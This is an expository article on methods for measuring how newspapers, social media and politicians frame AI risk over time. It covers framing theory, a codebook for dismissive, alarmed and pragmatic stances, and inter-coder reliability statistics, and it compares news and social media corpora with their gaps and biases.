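# Measuring how public framing of AI risk has shifted, using large text corpora

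## What a frame is and what a text corpus can show about it

Studies of AI risk framing measure how newspapers, social media users and politicians present the dangers of artificial intelligence, and how that presentation changes over time. They use a corpus, a defined collection of texts gathered for analysis, such as every article one newspaper printed in a decade or the full record of a parliament. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses 371,312 English-language newspaper articles on AI and related technology, from 2018 to mid-2024, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. No team can read that much, so researchers often write rules for labelling a text, label a sample by hand and use software to label the rest. For AI risk, the labels might be dismissive (the danger is unreal or overblown), alarmed (it is grave and urgent) and pragmatic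 (it is real, and ordinary measures can manage it).

People who ask whether coverage has grown more alarmed often want to know whether the public has become more alarmed, or whether a law that looked hopeless three years ago could now pass. A corpus is evidence about texts. Conclusions about the public or the legislature need other evidence, and it is easy to draw them without noticing that this evidence is missing.

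### What counts as a frame

The communication scholar Robert Entman gives the most useful definition for this purpose in *Framing* (1993). To frame, in his definition, is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular view of it. That view can have four parts: what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what the remedy should be. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

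The same four parts apply to AI. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient files. One columnist writes that companies are racing to build systems they cannot control, that this is a reckless gamble with other people's lives, and that governments must halt it. Another writes that a vendor skipped testing, that this was careless, and that hospitals should buy only audited software. Both columnists have the facts right, but they differ in all four parts of the frame. A coder would label the first column "alarmed" and the second "pragmatic".

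Real articles rarely perform all four functions. Entman notes that one sentence can perform several of them, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame in a given text need not include all four. Much of the news about AI danger may only name a problem, so the codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) must specify how to handle such articles.

Omissions are even harder to detect. Entman notes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. It rarely mentioned negotiation. A researcher who counted support for only the first two remedies could have measured it accurately without noticing that the third was missing. Software that searches for words has particular trouble with omissions, because a missing remedy leaves no words to find. The researcher has to list the remedy in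 the codebook beforehand and then notice that its count is close to zero.

### Emphasis and wording

The word "framing" also covers a quite different effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described in different words. In an experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when they were told that 200 would be saved, but by only 22 percent when they were told that 400 would die.

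Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes the two kinds. Equivalence frames put the same information in different words, as in the disease experiment. "A 10 percent chance of catastrophe" and "a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe" are equivalence frames. Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or the economic consequences of poverty. Treating AI as a threat to national security or as a threat to wages is an emphasis frame, as are dismissive, alarmed and pragmatic framings.

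Some scholars want to drop emphasis frames altogether. Brugman reports their objection that an emphasis frame changes the information as well as its presentation, so its effects are hard to separate from those of related mechanisms such as agenda-setting (discussed below). Defenders reply that emphasis frames are more realistic, because politicians and journalists constantly stress one side of an issue over another but rarely restate one fact in two equivalent forms. For corpus research the defence seems clearly right, since newspapers contain many differences of emphasis but few matched pairs of sentences. However, the 50-point swing in the disease experiment came from equivalent wordings, so it can't be used to estimate how far an alarmed article moves its readers. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on linguistic framing and conclude that framing is powerful and that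 its effects are "not inevitable".

### The dangers at issue

A writer can hold that talk of extinction is nonsense and that job losses are an emergency. Labelling that writer "alarmed about AI" or "dismissive about AI" loses the point, so a coder has to record the danger along with the framing. Five dangers come up again and again:

- Present harms are those that AI systems already do in ordinary use, such as biased decisions, breaches of privacy and false information.
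- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.
- Job loss is the fall in employment or wages that could follow if AI automates a large share of work.
- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
- Extinction is the death of all human beings, which could follow from loss of control or from misuse.

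Official taxonomies divide AI risks differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify loss of control as a "malfunction", alongside made-up facts and flawed code, and leave bias and privacy to other assessments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a single category for catastrophic and existential risks, covering loss of control, deception by AI systems, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. A researcher who used that category could not later separate fear of losing control from fear of extinction. The boundary between misuse and present harm is also unclear. The World Internet Conference counts crime with AI among the risks that already cause harm, so an article about a deepfake scam fits both categories unless the codebook assigns it to one.

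### Attention, prevalence, tone and opinion

Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. A corpus gives direct access only to the text. Even within the text, researchers can measure several different things that sound alike.

Attention is how much writers say about a subject, usually measured as a share of all texts. Prevalence is the share of the relevant texts that use a given frame. Tone is how positive or negative the wording is. Public opinion is what people at large think, and elite opinion is what politicians, executives and prominent scientists think.

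The number of alarmed articles about AI can rise even as their share of the coverage of AI danger falls. Consider a hypothetical newspaper that prints 10,000 articles in April and 10,000 in May. In April, 200 articles discuss a danger from AI, of which 80 are alarmed, 100 pragmatic and 20 dismissive. In May, the legislature opens hearings on an AI safety bill and the number rises to 600, of which 150 are alarmed, 390 pragmatic and 60 dismissive.

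| Invented figures | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: articles on AI danger, as a share of all articles | 2% | 6% |
| Prevalence: alarmed articles, as a share of articles on AI danger | 40% | 25% |
| Alarmed articles, as a share of all articles | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Tone: negative words per 100 words in articles on AI danger | 3 | 4 |
| Public opinion: adults who tell a pollster that AI worries them | 50% | 50% |
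| Elite opinion: legislators who privately think the danger grave | unknown | unknown |

Attention tripled while the alarmed share fell by more than a third. The product of the two, in the third row, nearly doubled, from 0.8% (2% × 40%) to 1.5% (6% × 25%). It is therefore correct to say that alarm about AI fell or that it rose, depending on the measure. Prevalence shows how the paper treats AI danger when it covers the subject, while the product shows how often someone who leafs through the whole paper encounters alarm. Readers can't tell which of these a chart shows unless it labels the denominator, the total the researcher divided by.

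Tone was also a poor guide to the frame. The May articles use many negative words, such as "lawsuit," "accident" and "penalty," yet most of the writers want standards and inspections. In 1993, Entman criticized coders who infer a text's dominant meaning by adding up its positive and negative messages. This method ignores how prominent each message is and how the messages fit together, and software can now repeat the mistake across a million texts.

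The poll result in the invented example did not change, and the articles could not have shown that. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a real example of this limit. The share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44. Even a perfect count of newspaper articles could not have shown this split, because it doesn't record who read the articles or what they made of them.

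Elites write many of the texts in a corpus and reporters quote them in the rest, but their public statements may not reflect what they believe. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe may be sincere, may want a rule that burdens competitors, or both. Entman describes the frame in a news text as "the imprint of power", a trace of the people and interests that competed to dominate the text. On that view, a corpus is better evidence of whose account got into print than of what anyone privately believes. Anthis and colleagues supplemented their two corpora with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and they caution that the people who wrote the texts in both corpora are not representative of the population.

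### Agenda-setting and the Overton window

Two ideas often serve as bridges from coverage to politics, and neither holds up on text alone.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. In its basic form, it leaves open what people conclude about those issues. McCombs describes the usual test in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. Researchers rank issues by the amount of coverage over some weeks, rank the same issues by how many people name them when a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country, and correlate the two rankings. Most such comparisons give a correlation of +0.50 or better, where +1 would mean identical rankings. The test requires poll data, so researchers can't perform it with a corpus alone. A correlation also doesn't show that coverage influences readers, since journalists may follow their readers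 and both may follow events, so the case for agenda-setting also relies on laboratory experiments and on surveys that question the same people repeatedly.

Agenda-setting can also fail. McCombs cites the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal, when enormous and persistent coverage did not persuade Americans that the affair mattered to how well the president governed. McCombs's explanation is that people take their priorities from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The correlation with newspaper coverage was +0.29 among people who saw little relevance in the subject, and +0.68 among those who found it relevant and felt very unsure about it. In the invented example, then, agenda-setting would predict that more people name AI as an important problem in May, at least among those who think it concerns them, but not that more people are alarmed.

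The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without undue risk to their election. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. The stock example is Prohibition, the former US federal ban on alcohol, which virtually no politician would propose today. According to the Mackinac Center, the window shifts mostly as a society's values slowly change, and politicians usually follow these shifts rather than cause them.

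Writers on AI use the term more loosely. During the surge of extinction coverage in September 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) argued in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the window had opened to the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. The evidence was mainly that a post by a departing Anthropic employee had drawn more than 100 million views and that two US senators had taken up the theme. The senators' involvement deserves some weight because the concept is about people like them, but the view count shows little beyond the post's reach. The window also concerns policies, whereas "AI could kill everyone" is a belief. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, which is a policy, but Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which doesn't commit him to voting for anything.

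Lichtenberg also raises an alternative, the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. Both a cascade and a real change of mind would appear in a corpus as a jump in attention. A corpus can show that writers mention a pause on AI development more often, and whether they treat it seriously or as a joke. To show that a politician can safely back a pause, a researcher needs polls on that policy, a record of who sponsored and voted for it, and some idea of how those politicians fared at the next election.

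### The steps of a measurement

The work runs from a question to an interpretation, and each step has its own way of going wrong.

1. The researcher fixes the question: which danger, which quantity, whose texts, which years. With a vague question such as "has the mood changed?", it is tempting to pick whichever figure moved and call it the answer.
2. The researcher writes the codebook. If its rules are loose, two coders will label the same article differently and the results will depend on who did the coding.
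3. The researcher assembles the corpus by choosing outlets, dates and search terms. If a tabloid joins the database halfway through, alarm may seem to rise although no outlet has changed how it writes.
4. People label a hand-coded sample, and software labels everything else. The software may mark a column that mocks talk of extinction as alarmed, because all the alarming words are there.
5. The researcher compares the software's labels with the hand-coded sample and corrects the totals for its errors. A single correction for the whole period will mislead if the software was accurate on the articles of 2019 and poor on those of 2026.
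6. The researcher estimates the trend, with a margin of uncertainty. One dramatic event in the final months can pass for a lasting change.
7. The researcher interprets the result. The commonest temptation at this point is to write "the public" when the data contain only newspapers.

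## Defining dismissive, alarmed and pragmatic so that coders agree

Several researchers have already sorted talk about AI into a few named positions. Borrowing one of their schemes would be the easiest way to get a codebook, but none of the schemes below directly measures dismissive, alarmed and pragmatic framing. Where they don't fit these three categories, they show which rules a codebook needs.

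### Two published schemes

The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises four narratives about generative AI that Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues described in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. In the existential risk narrative, future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps extinction. Effective accelerationists want rapid development and consider the risks minimal compared with the benefits. A third group puts current problems, such as deepfakes and environmental damage, ahead of speculative ones. Supporters of the "balanced risks" narrative want to govern immediate and existential risks together.

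*VET* (Morris, 2026) places a text on three dimensions: valence (how good or bad AI is), effectiveness (how weak or powerful it is) and trajectory (how fast it improves, spreads and changes society). "Hype" texts describe AI as good, powerful and fast. "Doom" texts describe it as bad, powerful and fast, and "denial" texts as bad, weak and slow. "Normalcy" texts are neutral to positive about AI and describe it as moderately effective and slow.

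The table gives the label a coder would most likely assign to each narrative, separately for two dangers.

| Scheme | Narrative | Extinction | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Existential risk | Alarmed | Unspecified |
| Gilardi and colleagues | Effective accelerationist | Dismissive | Dismissive |
| Gilardi and colleagues | Immediate societal risks | Dismissive or silent | Alarmed or pragmatic |
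| Gilardi and colleagues | Balanced risks | Pragmatic | Pragmatic |
| VET | Hype | Dismissive or silent | Dismissive or silent |
| VET | Doom | Alarmed | Unspecified |
| VET | Denial | Dismissive | Usually alarmed |
| VET | Normalcy | Dismissive or pragmatic | Pragmatic or silent |

Alarm about extinction fits both schemes well, but dismissal of it doesn't, because accelerationists and deniers dismiss the risk for nearly opposite reasons. Accelerationists think AI is too beneficial to slow down, while deniers think it is too weak to be dangerous, and the two groups would vote differently on almost any AI bill.

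Pragmatic framing fits VET worst of the three because it is a belief about remedies, and VET has no dimension for those. It resembles normalcy, which Morris expects would fall under "balanced risks" in Gilardi's scheme, but normalcy is mainly a belief about speed. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years and thinks mandatory testing can handle it is pragmatic but very far from normalcy. VET can't separate that person from one who wants a worldwide halt.

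Both schemes also bundle a danger with an attitude to it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) do the same in *The Stories We Govern By*, which compares existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. Bundling works well for the manifesto-style texts they studied because people who write manifestos hold whole packages of views, whereas a reporter covering a Senate hearing usually doesn't.

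Morris designed VET to help the public judge claims about AI, and argues that all four narratives exaggerate something. To decide whether a text exaggerates, a coder has to make forecasts about AI. The labels used here could also lead coders to judge the claims, since "pragmatic" sounds like praise and coders may give it to articles they agree with. The codebook should therefore define each label by what the text claims, whether or not the claim is true.

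### Why one scale from calm to alarmed fails

Coding dismissive, alarmed and pragmatic as separate categories reveals changes that the average on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (alarmed) can hide, although the scale would be quicker to use and its average easy to chart. Suppose that half the articles about extinction in one year are dismissive and score 1, and half are alarmed and score 5. If every article the next year is pragmatic and scores 3, the average is 3 in both years, although every writer has changed position. The scale treats pragmatic framing as a midpoint, but a pragmatic writer may think the danger as grave as an alarmed writer does and disagree only about what to do.

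Such a scale also tempts coders to judge by tone. *Stance Detection* (2023) separates sentiment (positive or negative feeling) from stance (how someone would answer a proposition). Its example is a person who is "so excited" to see Donald Trump out of the White House, which combines positive sentiment with a negative stance. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well hand-assigned sentiment labels predict stance. The F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 61.0 when the tweet's opinion was about the target itself and 15.7 when it was about something else. Columns about AI danger contain many opinions of the second kind, usually about technology executives.

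*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found a similar gap in news articles. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from China, India and the Middle East. Adjusting for sentiment cut the difference to 5.0 points, so tone accounted for much of it but not all. The paper's "caution" category, however, covers both harm and regulation. If North American coverage had shifted from calls for a halt to calls for audits, the share of articles in that category might not have changed.

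In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded whether 208 American newspaper articles stressed AI's costs or benefits, and coded hype as a separate variable. Because they didn't combine the two into a single scale of enthusiasm, they could see that *The Wall Street Journal* stressed benefits in 58 percent of its articles, far more than the other two newspapers, but used no more hype than they did and ran several pieces attacking it.

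### A codebook with two questions

Using the codebook below, coders record which danger a text discusses and then what stance someone takes towards it. The unit of coding is one voice on one danger within one article, where a "voice" is the writer or a person the writer quotes or paraphrases.

1. List each danger in the article: present harms, misuse, job loss, loss of control, extinction, or "unspecified catastrophe". If there are none, record "no danger" and stop.
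2. For each danger, list every voice that discusses it, with the speaker's employer and role.
3. If the voice presents the danger as unreal, greatly exaggerated or a distraction, label the pair "dismissive" and record which of those grounds the voice gives.
4. If the voice presents the danger as grave and calls for urgent or exceptional action, label the pair "alarmed". Exceptional action includes halts, bans and emergency powers. A statement that time is short and nobody has an adequate plan also counts.
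5. If the voice presents the danger as real and manageable through testing, standards, insurance, ordinary law or similar means, label the pair "pragmatic".
6. Otherwise label the pair "unframed".

Coders give each pair only one label, the first that fits. They therefore label a speaker who wants both audits and an immediate pause as alarmed. Different pairs can get different labels, so coders can label one article as alarmed about job loss and dismissive about extinction.

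Coders will disagree most about step 4. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One coder could label it alarmed because it ranks AI with nuclear war, while another could label it pragmatic because governments handle pandemics with fairly ordinary public health measures. Alarmed seems the better label, since a global priority is urgent, but it matters more that the codebook records the decision and that every coder follows it.

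The codebook should also name the remedies that count as exceptional. Compulsory testing before release might seem drastic to a coder in an article from 2022 and routine in one from 2026. If coders go by their own sense of what is ordinary, the share coded as pragmatic will rise even if the proposals have not changed.

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), an analysis of headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, codes every death or case count as "risk amplification", even when the headline contains no threatening words. Coders can apply that rule consistently, but it puts a sober statistic in the same category as a scare story. The opposite rule works better for AI: a bare number, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, counts as unframed unless someone in the text says what should follow from it. The measles study tested its rules on 20 headlines and locked them before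 labelling the rest. This is good practice for any study of change over time, because changing a rule halfway through can create an apparent trend even if the framing hasn't changed.

### Whose frame counts

Coding by sentence is quick, but a columnist may repeat "AI will kill us all" to mock it, and a coder can't tell that from the sentence alone. Coding by article supplies the context but forces the coder to choose one label when two sides get equal space. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), for example, reports that its two expert coders disagreed about whether an article focused on its villain or its victim when it discussed both at similar length and depth.

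Coding each voice separately means coders don't have to choose one frame for the whole article. Suppose an article quotes a researcher who wants AI development halted and an official who says existing regulators can cope, and the reporter takes no side. The coder records the researcher as alarmed, the official as pragmatic and the reporter as unframed. The article then counts towards both the alarmed and the pragmatic share, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent, and any chart of them needs a note explaining this.

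Separating voices also matters because sources sway coverage toward their own views. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71 percent of articles quoting only people invested in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles quoting no such people. Even so, 21 percent of the articles quoting only invested people mainly stressed costs, because the journalists had added their own criticism.

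It makes sense to publish both the share of articles in which any voice is alarmed and the share in which the writer is. The first is closer to what readers encounter. The second better shows how journalists themselves present the danger, though incompletely, because choosing whom to quote is also an editorial decision.

Coders need care to tell apart the voices in an article. Jacob Coxon, the departing Anthropic employee whose post spread widely in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon at length, but the word "chilling" in its first sentence is the reporters' own. A follow-up, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), describes an "online panic" and includes the question of why humanity is racing towards a technology its builders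 fear. The reporters attribute that question to lawmakers, investors and ordinary people, so coders assign it to the voice "unnamed others". The words "chilling" and "panic" aren't enough to code the reporters as alarmed, because neither proposes any action.

### Hard cases

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development, citing a danger to humanity. Lennard (2026) doesn't guess whether they believe it, but argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" either way. One coder will label the article dismissive, while another will correctly object that Lennard never denies that AI could kill everyone.

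The definition of a dismissive framing includes calling a danger a distraction, so the extinction pair is dismissive, with "distraction" as its only ground. The pair for present harms is alarmed, because Lennard cites, with evident sympathy, mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. A researcher who finds it unfair to group Lennard with people who think extinction is impossible can recount without the pairs whose only ground is "distraction". Whether extinction talk distracts people is a separate question, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) address in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

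Similar pieces from the same month show why the grounds are worth recording. Ball (2026) used both grounds in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day as Lennard's column. The summary line of Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) sets aside a possible future catastrophe to focus on the havoc AI is already causing. Setting a subject aside is not the same as calling it unreal, so on that line alone the future catastrophe is unframed.

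Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is harder to code. The headline makes an exceptional demand, but only of people who already believe in the danger. The summary line leaves open whether AI could cause extinction, while warning of other catastrophic harms. The codebook needs a rule that a premise borrowed from an opponent does not count as the writer's own stance. Under that rule, coders would not assign a frame on extinction from the headline and summary line.

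Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from current models low. A coder might take that remark as dismissive or pragmatic, but it concerns different systems from his statements about extinction, which are coded as alarmed.

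Critics see an ulterior motive in such warnings. Kayser-Bril argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that executives stress future catastrophe to make today's documented harms look small and to present themselves as the only people who can control AI. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Coxon insisted that the fear is not a marketing stunt and that executives also express it in private. Coders can't determine motive from the text and shouldn't try, so the label describes only the claim. Analysts can use the employer column to recompute the trend without AI companies.

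Legal disclosures need the same treatment. AI companies that go public must list their risks for investors, and Fortune (2026) notes that these could include existential risks. If a company lists extinction because securities law requires it, and proposes no response, the disclosure is an unframed pair.

An article about AI that never mentions a danger, such as a report on a new medical chatbot, is silent rather than dismissive. It counts toward the total of AI articles but not toward the total of articles about AI danger. This rule affects technology boosters most. An essay that promises cures and abundance without mentioning risk is silent, while one that calls the risks minimal is dismissive. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, from the year before ChatGPT, 18 percent of articles mentioned only benefits. If coders marked those articles as dismissive, a later rise in risk coverage would look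 like a sharp fall in dismissal.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Once the rules exist, at least two people label the same items independently. It helps to measure their agreement on which items are relevant separately from their agreement on labels. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) did this for a news codebook with seven frames. Its coders agreed on 98.8 percent of decisions about whether an article was relevant and 95.14 percent of decisions about frames.

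Raw percentages like these flatter the coders, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are invented labels from two coders for 100 voice-danger pairs, with unframed pairs left out for simplicity.

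| | Coder 2: dismissive | Coder 2: alarmed | Coder 2: pragmatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: dismissive | 27 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Coder 1: alarmed | 1 | 37 | 2 | 40 |
| Coder 1: pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The coders agree on 27 + 37 + 26 = 90 of 100 pairs, the sum of the diagonal. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.34. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.85.

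Now suppose that nearly all the pairs are pragmatic, as they might be in a trade magazine.

| | Coder 2: dismissive | Coder 2: alarmed | Coder 2: pragmatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: dismissive | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Coder 1: alarmed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coder 1: pragmatic | 3 | 2 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 93 | 100 |

The coders still agree on 90 pairs, but chance agreement is now 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.867, and kappa falls to 0.25. At least one coder chose alarmed in five pairs, and both chose it in only one, so a study of alarm built on these labels would be close to worthless despite the 90 percent agreement.

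A single category can dominate a real corpus. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted research papers by how they engage with the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, and 95.4 percent fell into one category, "disengagement". Someone who gave every paper that label without reading any would match their results 95.4 percent of the time, but would miss all 32 papers in the most hostile category.

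Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For unordered labels, expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all those the coders assigned will differ. In the balanced table that chance is 0.663, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.663 = 0.85. In the lopsided table it is 0.133, so alpha is 0.25. With two coders and a sample this size, the two statistics barely differ, but alpha also handles three or more coders and items that some of them skipped.

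Alpha also has versions for ordered categories, which count disagreements between neighboring categories less than disagreements between distant ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, the same data score 0.743 as unordered labels and 0.815 as ranks. Using the ordered version to get a higher score would be a mistake here, because ranking dismissive, pragmatic and alarmed reintroduces the single scale from calm to alarmed.

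Many researchers aim for an alpha of at least 0.80, and the three coders employed by Vicsek and colleagues generally exceeded it. Overall alpha can be high even when coders agree poorly on one category, so a study of alarm should also report alpha for "alarmed" against everything else. In the lopsided table, the coders agree on that distinction for 96 of 100 pairs, but alpha is only 0.32.

Even that figure is unstable with so few alarmed pairs. If Coder 2 changed one label from pragmatic to alarmed to match Coder 1, the overall kappa would rise from 0.25 to 0.36. The practical solution is to add texts that probably contain the rare framing to the agreement test, and to exclude them from any estimate of how common the framing is.

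When agreement stays low, coders can merge the categories they confuse. The measles researchers did this when their coders could not separate neutral headlines from positive ones, leaving two categories, "negative" and "non-negative". This did little harm to their study, because their main interest was elsewhere. Merging "alarmed" with "pragmatic", however, would remove the distinction that a study of AI risk framing sets out to measure. Coders who confuse those two should instead go through their disagreements one by one, rewrite the rule that caused them, and test the new rule on articles neither coder has seen.

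## Choosing the texts and the denominator

Even when coders agree on what counts as alarmed and label every article correctly, the researcher's choice of articles, or of the total to divide by, can create or hide a trend.

### The main sources

| Source | Coverage | Access | Duplicates | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiva, ProQuest, LexisNexis | Licensed newspapers and magazines, often over decades | Paid subscription, usually with limits on bulk use | Several editions of one article | Good for long-licensed titles, but contracts end |
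| Media Cloud | Online news worldwide, about 26,000 active sources | Free counts and links, no full text | One text at two web addresses counts twice | Volume has fallen since 2022 |
| GDELT | Online news worldwide, some television | Free links and machine-made data | Up to 20% of event records | Many links die within months |
| Television transcripts | Mostly large networks and well-known shows | Databases, broadcasters' websites | Repeat broadcasts | Shows begin and end |
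| X (formerly Twitter) | Public posts | No free academic search since 2023 | Reposts, automated accounts | Broken in 2023 |
| Reddit | Public posts and comments | Restricted since 2023 | Cross-posts | Communities grow, split and close |

Factiva, ProQuest and LexisNexis license text from publishers, including paywalled articles. They suit a study of a few large newspapers over a long period. For *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024), a study of sudden surges in news coverage, researchers bought 1,187,607 articles from three American newspapers, covering 1996 to 2016, under a LexisNexis licence. But a newspaper can license only text it holds the rights to, so a database may lack agency stories that appeared in print. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, call commercial services expensive and often too poorly documented for rigorous analysis. They run a free alternative, so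 they are not neutral, but a buyer can check a database's coverage by picking ten random dates, listing the AI articles from those dates in the newspaper's own archive, and counting how many the database holds.

Media Cloud held more than 1.8 billion online news stories by December 2025. A user enters a query and a list of outlets, and gets the number of matching stories per day and their share of everything those outlets published. Media Cloud doesn't provide the article text for copyright reasons, so anyone who wants to code frames must fetch it from the publishers. The archive grew quickly when the team added many sources at once, as in 2013 and 2017. Its volume has declined since 2022, and Bermejo and colleagues are unsure why. They suspect that publishers are blocking automated collection in the era of generative AI, or that fewer sites offer the feeds Media Cloud uses to find new stories.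 Either way, a raw count of AI stories from this archive will probably understate growth since 2022.

An older fault could have had the opposite effect. Media Cloud (2022) warned users that most of its data other than story counts was incomplete from 15 September 2021 to 5 May 2022, and that the counts were also unreliable for parts of that period. A researcher who downloaded links soon afterwards would have had too few articles from just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would make the later rise look steeper. The team finished reprocessing the archive in September 2025, so the same query can now return different results. A study should therefore report its download date as well as the dates of its articles.

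GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, collects online news every 15 minutes, and its software records who did what to whom in each article. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) compared 1,200 of these records with the original articles. The participants and event type were right in about 56 percent of records from English articles and 53 percent of those from articles in other languages. GDELT's coverage was much better, with 94.4 percent of 500 leading news websites included. The errors are a good reason to avoid the event records, but they matter less to someone who uses GDELT only to find articles to read. GDELT's headlines also need checking. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) drew 6.28 million headlines about large American companies from Media Cloud and rejected GDELT's, many of which were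 cut off, garbled or repeated.

In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022) used GDELT to study protests in six European countries. They argue that such a dataset is the product of many processing steps that users barely see, and that its size makes it look more valid than it is.

Television reaches people who don't read newspapers, but its coverage is hard to count. One transcript can cover an hour and a dozen subjects, so researchers have to split it into segments before calculating what share concerns AI. They often have to assemble the transcripts themselves, too. *Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs* (2024) combined Media Cloud articles with scraped transcripts for three sources, and its corpus included the Fox News programmes of Tucker Carlson, Laura Ingraham and Sean Hannity. The study chose outlets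 to match the media diets in a Gallup survey, which is sensible for comparing coverage with opinion.

### Social media and political speech

From 2021, academics could search Twitter's full archive for free. The company closed that service in 2023, the year it became X, and Bermejo and colleagues write that researchers can no longer pull rich data from X or Facebook. The break came within months of ChatGPT's release and close to the 2023 statement on extinction, so a researcher who switched that year to a bought or scraped sample can't easily separate the effect of the switch from the effect of those events. Running both methods over the same few months would help, but only someone who saved the old data can do that. Collecting the old posts again gives a different sample, because people delete posts and close accounts.

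The population of verified Twitter accounts also changed. A verified badge used to indicate a public figure, a journalist or an organisation, but by the spring of 2023 almost anyone could buy one. A series limited to verified accounts, like the one Anthis and colleagues built, would mix two populations if it spanned that change.

Reddit also restricted access in 2023, when it began charging for heavy use and cut off Pushshift, the archive many researchers relied on. That June, about two weeks after the extinction statement appeared, thousands of Reddit communities closed for days in protest. A dip in discussion of AI danger at that point could simply be due to the protest.

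Political records also have gaps. For *CoCoHD*, Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected transcripts of 32,435 US congressional hearings from 1997 to January 2024. They could find none for the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic led officials to put video ahead of text. Plotting those years as zero would wrongly suggest that debate collapsed. Transcripts can also take months or even years to appear, so the latest part of any such series will understate how much debate there was.

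### Writing the query

Precision and recall measure how well a search query works. Precision is the share of the returned articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant articles that the query returns. Suppose outlets published 1,000 articles about AI in 2021, and a query returns 1,200 articles, 900 of which are about AI. Its precision is 900/1,200, or 75 percent, and its recall is 900/1,000, or 90 percent.

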